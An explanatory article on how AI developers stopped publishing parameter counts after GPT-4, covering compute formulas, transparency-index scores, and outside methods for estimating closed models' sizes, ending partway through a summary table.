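# Undisclosed parameter counts: how AI developers stopped publishing model size after GPT-4

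## What is a parameter count, and why did OpenAI withhold GPT-4's?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and its parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. The parameter count, or model size, is the number of parameters, usually given in billions (B) or trillions (T). For years developers stated the figure at the top of their papers and often included it in the model's name. But in March 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4 without disclosing its parameter count. Most developers of leading closed models (models that outsiders can use only through the developer's or a partner's service) now withhold the figure too.

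### Parameters, tokens and training compute

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first and longest phase of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a document, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's numerical parameters to improve later predictions. These parameters store what the model learns.

Size also drives cost. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, showed how to work it out. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so two operations. Passing back through the network to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, which brings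 the total to six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For GPT-3 that is 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula leaves out attention, a part of the calculation that typically adds less than 10%.

It also assumes that the model is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each token. For example, a hypothetical model with 10B shared parameters and eight experts of 10B each has 90B parameters in total. If it sends each token through two experts, it uses 10B + 2 × 10B = 30B parameters per token, called its active parameters. Training it on a trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what a dense 90B model would need. The developer still has to keep all 90B in memory, because the next token may need different experts.

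So the same model can be called a 90B model or a 30B model, depending on which parameters are counted. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*, Grok-1, from Elon Musk's company xAI, has 314B parameters in total and uses two of its eight experts per token, and its headline figure is the total. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), from the Gemma team at Google DeepMind, instead defines its mixture-of-experts model by the active count. A parameter count can therefore be badly misleading if it isn't labeled as total or active.

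### What developers published before GPT-4

Brown and colleagues could trace the growth of language models in one sentence because developers had published their models' sizes: 100 million parameters in 2018, then 1.5 billion for OpenAI's GPT-2, then 8, 11 and 17 billion for models from other groups. They trained eight versions of GPT-3, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and published the number of layers, layer width, learning rate and compute for each. They trained models of different sizes largely to learn whether performance rose smoothly with size, and for most tasks it did.

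Google also published model sizes. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, announced a dense model with 540 billion parameters, which Google had trained on 6,144 chips.

### What OpenAI left out

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is close to a hundred pages long but addresses model size in a single sentence. In it, OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons for giving "no further details about the architecture (including model size)". For the same reasons, OpenAI also withheld which chips it had used, how much compute the training took, and how it had put together the dataset and trained the model. The report describes GPT-4's design and training only in generic terms, as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback on its answers. OpenAI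 also said it planned to share more technical details with third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

The GPT-4 technical report describes how OpenAI's engineers predicted the model's final error rate from much smaller models, some trained with 10,000 times less compute, by fitting a curve that relates error to compute. OpenAI was careful to rescale the compute axis on the published chart so that GPT-4 sits at exactly 1, which lets readers see that the prediction worked without showing how large any of the models were.

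OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that GPT-4 performs better than its predecessor because it is a larger model with more parameters (*GPT-4 is bigger and better than ChatGPT—but OpenAI won’t say why*, 2023). But OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would not say how much larger: "It's pretty competitive out there."

In two other interviews that week in March 2023, Sutskever said OpenAI was withholding details of GPT-4 mainly because of competition. The technical report gives both competition and safety as reasons, without ranking them. Sutskever told Fortune that safety would become a reason for limiting information in the future, as models grew more capable, Kahn reported in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’* (2023). He told The Verge's Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", according to *OpenAI co-founder on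 company’s past approach to openly sharing research*. Vincent also asked whether OpenAI was keeping its training data secret for fear of copyright suits. Sutskever replied that data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for "pretty much the same reason we don't disclose the number of parameters".

### What researchers replied

The reaction was mostly hostile. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Vice that as a scientist she found it hard to rely on results she could not verify or replicate. Thomas Wolf, a Hugging Face cofounder, compared OpenAI's scientific communication to press releases. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that a company has every right to stop others from copying its product, but he objected that OpenAI had published something that looked like an academic paper, with benchmark scores that nobody outside could check.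 The researcher Anna Rogers concluded, in a passage Willison quoted in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, that a model that is not open and reasonably reproducible should not count as a required point of comparison in research.

Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was more sympathetic. She told Vincent that OpenAI's reasons were good, but that individual companies should not make such decisions alone, and she wanted independent third parties to play a larger part.

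Very little of this criticism was about the parameter count. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, whose complaint the press quoted most, was talking about the training data. He argued that without it, nobody can tell which biases the model has or where it is likely to fail. Luccioni and Falcon wanted results they could check, and knowing that a model has 175 billion parameters does not let anyone rerun a benchmark. Of all the details OpenAI listed as withheld, the model's size would probably have helped these critics least.

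### Does either reason justify hiding the number?

On competition, Falcon said rivals had caught up with OpenAI before because they "knew what the recipe was", meaning the training techniques, and he thought that the data would eventually matter more than the model or the methods. Size is a small part of a recipe. In a table from Brown and colleagues, the 2.7B version of GPT-3 has over seven times as many parameters as the earlier RoBERTa-Large, but training them took nearly the same compute because RoBERTa-Large saw 2 trillion tokens and GPT-3 only 300 billion. A rival who knew the two sizes and assumed equal amounts of data would have misjudged the relative training compute by a factor of about seven. Mixture-of-experts designs add another unknown, the share of parameters used for each token.

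The parameter count is still useful to a competitor. A company deciding how large a training run to fund would like to know what size of model produced GPT-4's results, since otherwise it can only find out by spending the money. The active parameter count also gives a rough idea of what each answer costs to produce. At two operations per active parameter per token, GPT-3 needs about 350 billion operations for every token it writes, and anyone who can estimate that figure for a rival's product can start guessing at its profit margin. OpenAI therefore had a reason to withhold the count, but that reason concerns budgets and prices and is only loosely related to copying the model.

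The safety reason is much weaker when applied to the parameter count alone. Someone who wants to use GPT-4 to write malware needs access to the model, and knowing its size provides neither access nor instructions. Sutskever argued that developers should not open-source models once they can easily cause great harm. That argument applies to releasing the parameters themselves and the methods for producing them, rather than to disclosing how many parameters there are.

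Publishing the parameter count could perhaps lead to harm in one way. A less careful developer might learn from it what scale is enough and build a similar model without the precautions. But this is still a concern about competition, only with a more worrying competitor, and OpenAI had already announced that making the model bigger had helped.

OpenAI's earlier practice doesn't support the safety reason either. The GPT-3 paper has a section on misuse and still gives the model's size. To measure one of the risks, Brown and colleagues asked people to tell news articles written by models of different sizes from articles written by humans, and found that people got worse at it as the models grew. That result would have been much harder to state or use without the sizes.

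### How the practice spread

Google followed within two months, giving no parameter counts when it launched PaLM 2 in May 2023, as TechCrunch noted. It had published the figure for the first PaLM a year earlier. Like OpenAI, Google did say whether its new model was larger or smaller than the last, and wrote that PaLM 2 had "fewer parameters to serve". CNBC then reported from internal documents that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters, compared with 540 billion for the original. A Google spokesperson declined to comment.

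Google's public explanation differed from OpenAI's. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president at DeepMind, told reporters that larger is not always better and that the number of parameters is a poor guide to what a model can do, according to TechCrunch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a similar argument in April. Meyer (2023) reported that Altman told an event at MIT that the era of ever larger models was ending, and that he preferred to talk about capability. He compared the interest in parameter counts to chipmakers' race for higher gigahertz figures in the 1990s and 2000s, and complained that the number gets "way too much focus", according to Futurism's *We are not here to jerk ourselves off about parameter count*.

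This is in tension with the competition reason. If the count reveals so little about a model, publishing it would give rivals little advantage. Both views could be right if the count misleads customers but is useful to engineers, though that is a narrower claim than either executive made.

OpenAI's position on GPT-4 did not change for at least a year. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on what they disclose, and its May 2024 report on the company, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, still quotes the sentence from March 2023 to explain what is missing. The company's tone on openness changed later. In 2023 Sutskever had told Vincent that OpenAI's founding commitment to sharing its research was "flat out" wrong. On January 31, 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek had unsettled the industry, Altman said that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" on openness, according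 to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He was answering a question about whether OpenAI would consider publishing its research, and parameter counts are at most a small part of that.

Developers never stopped publishing parameter counts for open-weight models. Hiding them would be pointless, since anyone can download the parameters and count them. Google DeepMind, for example, still gives sizes for its Gemma models, including a 12B model in the 2026 generation. The same company can thus publish sizes for one family of models and withhold them for another, depending on how it releases each one.

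Musk is the main exception among the makers of closed models, but his figures are hard to use. At an investment conference in November 2025, he said that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. That implies 3 trillion for Grok 4, but *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, a write-up from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists it at 1.7 trillion. In July 2026, Musk announced 1.5 trillion parameters for the upcoming Grok 4.6 and 2.1 trillion for Grok 4.7, according to tbreak's *Grok 4.6 and 4.7*. Either xAI had halved its model since Grok 4, or at least one of the figures is wrong or counts something different. Outsiders have no easy way to find out which, because remarks on stage and posts on X don't come with the kind of table that Brown and colleagues printed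 for GPT-3.

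## What do the transparency index scores show about who discloses model size?

The most systematic record of which developers disclose parameter counts is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which researchers at Stanford and other universities published in 2023, 2024 and 2025. (Foundation models are large models, such as GPT-4, that people adapt to many uses.) In the first edition, two of ten developers disclosed the size of their main model. A year later, nine or ten of fourteen did, but OpenAI and Anthropic still withheld the figure, and Google and Amazon almost certainly did too.

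### How a developer earns the point for size

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, worth one point each. About a third of the indicators concern the resources used to build a model, a third the model itself, and a third its distribution and use. The researchers scored ten developers, each on a single flagship model, using public information. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed about 85% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. Developers could then contest their scores, and eight did.

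Model size is one of six indicators in a group called Model Basics. The other five are input modality (the kinds of data a model accepts, such as text or images), output modality, the model's components, its architecture, and whether the developer gathers the key facts in one document.

The size indicator reads, "For all components of the model, is the associated model size disclosed?" Under the scoring note, the answer should normally be a parameter count for each named component, to one significant figure. Stanford CRFM, which runs the index, reprints the note in its 2024 report on GPT-4.

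Requiring only one significant figure is lenient. At that precision, "100 billion" covers anything from about 95 to 150 billion, so a developer could earn the point while giving rivals only a rough idea of its model's size. The note also doesn't distinguish total from active parameters, so two developers of mixture-of-experts models could apparently both earn the point with figures that aren't comparable.

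### 2023: two out of ten

Developers earned 63% of the Model Basics points in 2023, the best result among the 13 main groups of indicators. Model size is part of this group, but developers earned only 20% of the points for it, compared with 72% for the group's other indicators. All ten developers described their model's inputs and outputs, but only three disclosed its components and only two its size, according to Stanford CRFM's summary of the results.

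The two developers that disclosed model size were Meta, for Llama 2, and Hugging Face, for BLOOMZ, since they were the only ones with all six points. Both models are open-weight. Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator from Stability AI, is also open-weight, but it earned five of the six points, and the one it missed must have been size.

Stability AI most likely missed that point because of the indicator's wording, even though anyone can download its model and count the parameters. A text-to-image model can consist of several separately trained parts, such as a text encoder, and the indicator requires a size for each part. Stability AI must have been the third developer to disclose its components, so it had named the parts but apparently hadn't stated their sizes. The researchers were scoring what developers had written down, so a size that outsiders could work out for themselves earned no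 credit.

A zero on this indicator can mean either that a model's size is missing from its documentation or that the size is secret. Stable Diffusion 2 is an example of the first, and anyone could fill in the missing figure in an afternoon. GPT-4 is an example of the second, since only OpenAI and the people it has told know the size.

The totals also show that some closed developers disclosed very little. Amazon and the Israeli company AI21 Labs earned two points each, which must have been the two for inputs and outputs. Customers need that information to use a model at all.

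### 2024: nine or ten out of fourteen

For the second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked 19 developers to report on all 100 indicators instead of searching for the information themselves. Fourteen agreed. Cohere and Inflection, neither of which had earned the size point in 2023, declined. The indicators and the scoring standard stayed the same, and the Model Basics average rose from 63% to 89%.

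The published percentages are enough to work out how many of the six points each returning developer earned, and from there who disclosed a size:

| Developer | Model in 2023 | Points | Size disclosed? | Model in 2024 | Points | Size disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 | 6 | Yes | Llama 2 | 6 | Yes |
| Hugging Face and partners | BLOOMZ | 6 | Yes | StarCoder | 6 | Yes |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 2 | 5 | No | Stable Video Diffusion | 6 | Yes |
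| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | 2 | No | Jurassic-2 | 6 | Yes |
| Google | PaLM 2 | 4 | No | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5 | Almost certainly not |
| Amazon | Titan Text | 2 | No | Titan Text Express | 5 | Probably not |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | 4 | No | Claude 3 | 3 | No |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 3 | No | GPT-4 | 3 | No |

The 14 developers could score up to six points each, or 84 in total. They scored 89%, or 75 points, so they missed nine. The table shows eight of those: three each for OpenAI and Anthropic, and one each for Google and Amazon. The six newcomers (Adept, Aleph Alpha, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and Writer) therefore missed only one point between them, so at least five must have disclosed their model's size.

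Of the other four developers, OpenAI missed the points for components, size and architecture, according to Stanford CRFM's report on GPT-4. The points the other three missed have to be inferred. A developer can hardly give the size of every component without naming the components, so earning the size point more or less requires earning the components point. Anthropic had only one point beyond the two for inputs and outputs, which rules out size. Google lacked components and size in 2023 and then gained one point, presumably for components. Amazon's case is the least certain. It gained three of a possible four points, and the one it missed was most likely size, which was the hardest of the four to get in 2023.

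Anthropic may have lost the point because the scoring changed, rather than because the company became more secretive. In 2023 the researchers sometimes gave credit for passages that the developers themselves did not think qualified. In 2024 the researchers gave no credit for anything a developer did not report.

### Where the improvement came from

The average rose from 63% to 89% mainly because returning developers raised their scores. The newcomers, several of which make small open-weight models, explain less than a quarter of the increase. Without Cohere and Inflection, which did not return, the 2023 average would have been 67%. The eight returning developers raised their average from there to 83%, mostly because AI21 Labs gained four points and Amazon three. Adding the newcomers, which earned 35 of their 36 possible points, brings the average to 89%.

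Disclosure of model size, by contrast, increased. The number of returning developers that disclosed it rose from two to four, and five or six newcomers did too. Two of those newcomers included the size in their models' names, Fuyu-8B and Mistral 7B.

The index weights every developer equally, so Adept's disclosure of Fuyu-8B's size counts as much as OpenAI's nondisclosure of GPT-4's, though far more people used GPT-4. Nine or ten out of fourteen is a fair estimate of how many companies are willing to publish a parameter count, but it greatly overstates how likely someone is to know the size of the model they are using, because the companies that withheld it include the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

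Developers also chose their own flagship in 2024. The researchers asked for the model with the most resources behind it and the greatest capabilities and impact, but they couldn't check the choice, and they acknowledged that a company might submit its most transparent model instead. Microsoft submitted Phi-2, a small open-weight model. Whatever its reason for doing so, its score for Phi-2 doesn't show what it would disclose about a large closed model.

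AI21 Labs is probably the most interesting case. It put forward the same closed model, Jurassic-2, in both years, and its Model Basics score rose from two points to all six. Within about half a year, it had disclosed a model size that researchers hadn't been able to find in public. It also published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process, and its overall score rose by 50 points. OpenAI also kept the same model, filed a report and had the same chance to add to it, but its overall score rose by one point. The only new information it provided was about detecting machine-generated content. OpenAI had withdrawn a tool for that because it was not accurate enough.

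### Open-weight and closed developers

In 2024, five or six of the six open-weight developers disclosed a model size, as did three or four of the eight closed developers. Developers that release their weights therefore almost always disclose size, but some closed developers do too.

Among the closed developers, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha, IBM and Writer disclosed the size of their models, with at most one exception, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI apparently did not. The first four sell mainly to other businesses, and pressure from those customers may have encouraged disclosure. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part in the index because customers had asked how transparent their products were. But Amazon sells to businesses too, so this can't be the full explanation. The first four may instead have had less to protect, since fewer rivals were trying to work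 out how they had built their models. The scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Disclosing a model's size also reveals little about a developer's overall openness. Bommasani and colleagues found in 2024 that open-weight developers did better mainly on data, labor and access to the model, and they warned that publishing weights does not necessarily bring openness about data or compute. This was clear by 2025, when DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30 points out of 100 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

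### The reasons developers gave

OpenAI had explained its silence publicly in 2023. The 2024 edition gave the researchers a chance to hear from other companies, because they spent weeks exchanging emails and holding video calls with the developers about individual scores. Bommasani and colleagues reported several kinds of reason for leaving an indicator blank, without naming the companies behind them:

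- For details of the model, some developers cited trade secrets. For training data, they cited legal exposure.
- Some did not have the information, and producing it would have been costly.
- Some depended on another company for it, for example on a cloud provider for energy figures.
- In large companies, lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives all had to sign off before anything could go out.

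Most of these reasons can't explain a missing parameter count, because a developer knows how many parameters its own model has and doesn't need to ask a supplier. That leaves trade secrets and the trouble of getting approval. If four departments have to approve the disclosure and it earns only one point out of 100, a company doesn't need a strong reason to withhold the number. Wan and colleagues similarly suggested in 2025 that the biggest companies, which all ranked in the middle, want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

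Bommasani and colleagues do not include safety among their examples. A developer may still have raised it, but its absence fits with OpenAI's chief scientist saying in 2023 that competition was the main reason.

Where developers saw a conflict with trade secrets, the researchers hoped to start by defining indicators narrowly enough that a company could answer without losing any advantage. Model size rounded to one significant figure seems to fit that approach, and AI21 Labs disclosed it, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not. Either they consider even a rough figure valuable to rivals, or nobody there thought the point was worth discussing.

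Some developers also said they share much more with their customers than with the public. Those private disclosures don't count toward the index, so a zero for size means the public doesn't know the number, though a large customer under a confidentiality agreement might.

### 2025: no separate score for size

The third edition's scores can't be compared with earlier ones on model size, because Wan and colleagues redesigned the indicators and made size part of a broader one called "basic model properties". A developer that published its parameter count but not its architecture could still score zero on this indicator, so a zero doesn't prove that the developer withheld the size. Checking requires reading the developer's written answers, which Stanford publishes next to the scores.

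A developer can answer a question in the index and still get no point. The first question in 2025 was about how developers acquire their training data. Google replied that it used "most of these industry methods" and gave examples of what its datasets contained, but it got no point, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*. Amazon listed licensing, crawling, synthetic generation and human annotation, and Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* records a point for it. Someone who saw only the two scores might well think, wrongly, that Google had refused to answer.

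The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall must come from the new questions and from changes in which companies took part. The researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

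Mistral's case shows how hard it is to separate the effects of reporting and openness on a score. In 2024 it filed its own report on an open-weight model with the size in its name. In 2025 it filed no report, and Wan and colleagues no longer counted its flagship model as open. Its score fell by 37 points, more than two-thirds of its 2024 score. Some of that drop probably reflects a real loss of openness, but it is unclear how much.

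AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that training its model took 6 × 10²³ FLOP. In 2025 it no longer disclosed its training compute, though it was still among the three highest-scoring companies.

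## How do outsiders estimate undisclosed sizes, and how accurate are they?

Outsiders have estimated the size of closed models from leaks, from the price and speed of the service, and from how much text and trivia a model can recall. Some of these methods usually come within a factor of two or three of the true size when tested on open-weight models. Estimates for closed models vary much more. Those from one test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 range from 1.5T to 10.4T parameters, depending on fairly arbitrary choices in the analysis.

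### The GPT-4 leak

George Hotz, founder of the self-driving startup Comma.ai, gave an early public figure for GPT-4's size in June 2023: eight experts of 220B parameters each, or 1.76T in total. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the programming framework PyTorch, replied that he "might have heard the same" and that people were passing such information around without saying it aloud, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

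A much more detailed account followed on July 10 in the newsletter SemiAnalysis. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, said they had gathered it from "many sources". They put the figures behind a paywall, but copies soon appeared on Twitter. According to these copies, GPT-4 has about 1.8T parameters in 120 layers and was trained on about 13T tokens. The copies listed 16 experts of about 111B parameters each, two of which process each token, and about 55B parameters that all tokens share. These figures are at least consistent with each other, since 16 × 111B + 55B is about 1.83T parameters in total, and 2 × 111B + 55B is 277B active for each token.

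Hotz's total is within a few percent of this one, though his number of experts differs. If insiders were passing the figure around, both accounts may come from the same rumor, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent estimates would be.

Patel and Wong also argued from hardware limits. To write one token, a server has to read every parameter it uses from memory. By their calculation, eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could not run a dense model with a trillion parameters at 33 tokens per second, the speed of a very fast reader, and the practical limit was around 300 billion parameters. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older chips, so if GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters, it had to be a mixture-of-experts model. This makes the leaked design plausible, but it isn't independent evidence for the total.

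Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later showed a model labeled "GPT-MoE" with 1.8T parameters in a presentation, and many viewers took it to be GPT-4, according to Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4*. Huang could well have known the real figure because Nvidia supplies the chips, but whoever made the slide could also have copied the number from the leak. Windows Report added that OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied the number.

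The leaked total is probably about right, but outsiders can't determine its margin of error. Later estimates of other models still start from it.

### Price and speed

A bigger model generally costs more to run and generates text more slowly. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, December 2024) used price and speed to estimate the size of GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo generated at most about 55 tokens per second, and GPT-4o generated 100 to 150.

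Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, compared these figures with an internal Epoch model of the speed and cost of running scaled-down versions of GPT-4 on Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 per chip per hour. The comparison suggested that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, or roughly 200B parameters, though Erdil said this could easily be off by a factor of two. The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slower and cost $15, was about 400B.

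The factor of two is Erdil's judgment, and it may be optimistic. OpenAI's profit margin is unknown, and the calculation assumes the leaked design of GPT-4 is accurate. Speed also depends mostly on active parameters. If GPT-4o uses a smaller share of its parameters at a time than GPT-4 did, it could have a much larger total and still run as fast.

Erdil thought models would not keep shrinking, and gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Erdil also gave a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

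### Factual recall

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, tried to estimate a model's size from the facts it can recall. The idea is that a model can work out the answer to a math problem, but it has to store a fact like the year a provincial museum opened. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes about 9 bits, and earlier experiments had found that language models hold roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a 1B model can store at most about 220 million such years. The number of facts a model can recall therefore sets a minimum on its parameter count, however good its training was.

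Li assembled 1,400 questions and sorted them into seven tiers of difficulty by which of six reference models could answer them. The easy questions include the capital of Portugal, and the hard ones include the founding date of a little-known university and the research area of an obscure computer scientist. A correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, with half a point for some partly correct answers.

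To turn scores into sizes, Li gave the test to 89 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line:

score ≈ 0.132 + 0.147 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Each tenfold increase in size added about 15 percentage points to a model's score. Li checked the fitted line by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.59, and 88% of the predictions were within a factor of three. For mixture-of-experts models, scores followed the total parameter count much more closely than the active count.

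GPT-5.5 scored 71.9%, which on this line corresponds to about 9.7T parameters, with a 90% band from 3.2T to 28.7T. The estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 were 5.3T and 4.1T.

Using the line to infer a model's size from its score magnifies small errors. An increase of one percentage point in the score raises the estimated size by about 17%, and an increase of five points more than doubles it. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is also six times larger than the largest model Li used to fit the line.

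### The dispute over 9.7T

After the 9.7T figure spread widely on Twitter, two contributors to the forum LessWrong reran Li's code. *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) reports two significant problems.

According to Li's paper, a model's score on a tier could fall below zero, but the code raised every negative tier score to zero. This mainly helped small models, which guess wildly when they don't know an answer. With negative scores kept, the average for models under 1B parameters fell from about 0.05 to −0.39, while the average for models over 500B fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. The line relating score to size became about twice as steep, so GPT-5.5's lead over the open models implied a much smaller difference in size.

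The second problem was that some questions were flawed. Sturb and LawrenceC flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, most of them hard questions. A quarter of the questions about researchers involved a name shared by at least two well-cited people. Another question asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, though Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson.

Both corrections together lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5T parameters, with a range of 256B to 8.3T, and the estimate for GPT-5 to 1.3T. Sturb and LawrenceC warned readers not to believe the 1.5T figure either. They took the drop as a sign that the method is fragile.

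One commenter challenged their correction too, asking why removing the floor was more correct, since any scoring formula is arbitrary and the corrected one predicted the sizes of open models less well. The share of variation that the line explains (R²) fell from 0.917 to 0.815. But a better fit on open models doesn't necessarily mean better estimates for closed ones. Sturb and LawrenceC had also tried a milder penalty for wrong answers, which fit the open models even better, at 0.925, but gave closed-model sizes that seemed "quite low" to them.

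Li replied in the comments with estimates for GPT-5.5 that ranged from 1.9T to 10.4T, depending on the scoring rule and the set of open models used. "Given this spread, no single point estimate is honest," Li wrote. Li added that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, so no score can go negative and the floor has no effect. Li also cleaned up the questions and fitted the line to 93 open models. The median error on those models is now a factor of 1.48, and the 90% band extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction. The revised estimates are about 4.7T parameters for GPT-5.5, with a band from 1.5T to 15.1T, and about 2.0T for GPT-5.

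Dropping the penalty means that a refusal now counts the same as a wrong answer, which can make a model that refuses often look smaller than it is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on the revised test, while its successor, Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1%. Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap in scores would imply that Sonnet 4 is less than one-twentieth the size of its predecessor, which is hard to believe. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

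Sturb and LawrenceC confirmed the original findings that recall rises steadily with size among open models and that newer open models recall no more than older ones of the same size. But they rejected using those findings to estimate the size of a particular closed model.

### What the recall test implies for Erdil's estimates

The three estimates for GPT-5 (4.1T, 1.3T and 2.0T) fall on both sides of the leaked 1.8T for GPT-4, so they don't show whether Erdil's forecast of larger models came true. Comparing models on the same test may be fairer, because some of the errors cancel. That comparison favors the forecast, since Li's first version put GPT-4 at only 666B, well below GPT-5 and also below Claude Opus 4 (1.4T) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.2T).

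The same comparison also counts against Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o. Li's first version put GPT-4o at 720B parameters, slightly more than GPT-4, while Erdil estimated it at an eighth of GPT-4's size. A possible explanation is that GPT-4's training data didn't repeat each fact often enough for the model to store everything it had room for. In that case, the test underestimates GPT-4's size, and both comparisons are weak evidence.

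### Memorized books

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates only a minimum size. Nearly every large training set contains *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution, so differences in how well models remember them should mostly reflect the models' capacity. Nikolić measured how often each model correctly predicted the next word in fragments of 37 such texts.

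Nikolić tested 19 dense open-weight models, from 8B to 405B parameters, predicting each model's size from the other 18. Every prediction was within a factor of two of the real size. Mixture-of-experts models were harder to estimate, so Nikolić calculated two minimum sizes for each and used the higher one. One was half the original estimate, to be safe, and the other came from comparing the model directly with the dense ones. The result was a true lower bound for all 16 mixture-of-experts models, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the real size. Halving was necessary because the original estimate could be too high, as with one 176B model estimated at 302B.

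Among closed models, the estimated minimum was 433B parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 405B for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all had the same estimated minimum of 111B. Nikolić suggested that OpenAI might be keeping its models the same size and improving them in other ways.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. Four of the open mixture-of-experts models also got a minimum of exactly 111B, and their real sizes are 397B, 400B, 424B and about 1T. Three OpenAI models with the same minimum could differ just as much. The 405B figure repeats for a similar reason. The largest dense models available for comparison had 405B parameters, so the direct comparison can't go any higher.

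These minimums rarely contradict Li's figures, but they don't narrow them much. The two methods do disagree on trends. Between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Haiku 4.5, Li's first estimate fell from 158B to 65B, while Nikolić's minimum rose from 35B to 49B. Li attributed the drop in score to more frequent refusals, so Nikolić's upward trend is more believable here.

### Output probabilities and response times

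Some AI services also report the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that their method, NightVision, can combine these probabilities with response times to reveal something about a model's size (*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*).

Outsiders can estimate a model's width (how many numbers it uses internally to represent a token) from its output probabilities, because width limits how many independent patterns those probabilities can form. The time a model takes to read a long prompt depends on both its width and its number of layers, so with an estimate of the width, outsiders can use that time to estimate the number of layers. They can then estimate the parameter count from these two figures by assuming a conventional design.

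Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open-weight models with up to 30B parameters. For models of at least 3B, its parameter estimates were off by about 53% on average when the true width was known, and by about 65% when they used NightVision's own estimate of the width.

The method is also very expensive. It typically needs around 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 even at a dollar per million tokens. A closed mixture-of-experts model would be especially hard to estimate, because adding experts can multiply the total parameter count without changing the width or the number of layers. Ellis and colleagues note that they haven't tested the timing step on mixture-of-experts models in deployment or on varied serving setups.

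### From open models to closed ones

| Method | Main assumption | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Leak (Patel and Wong) | The unnamed sources were right | Unknown |
| Price and speed (Erdil) | Outsiders can guess the hardware, the profit margin and the design | A factor of 2, by Erdil's own judgment |
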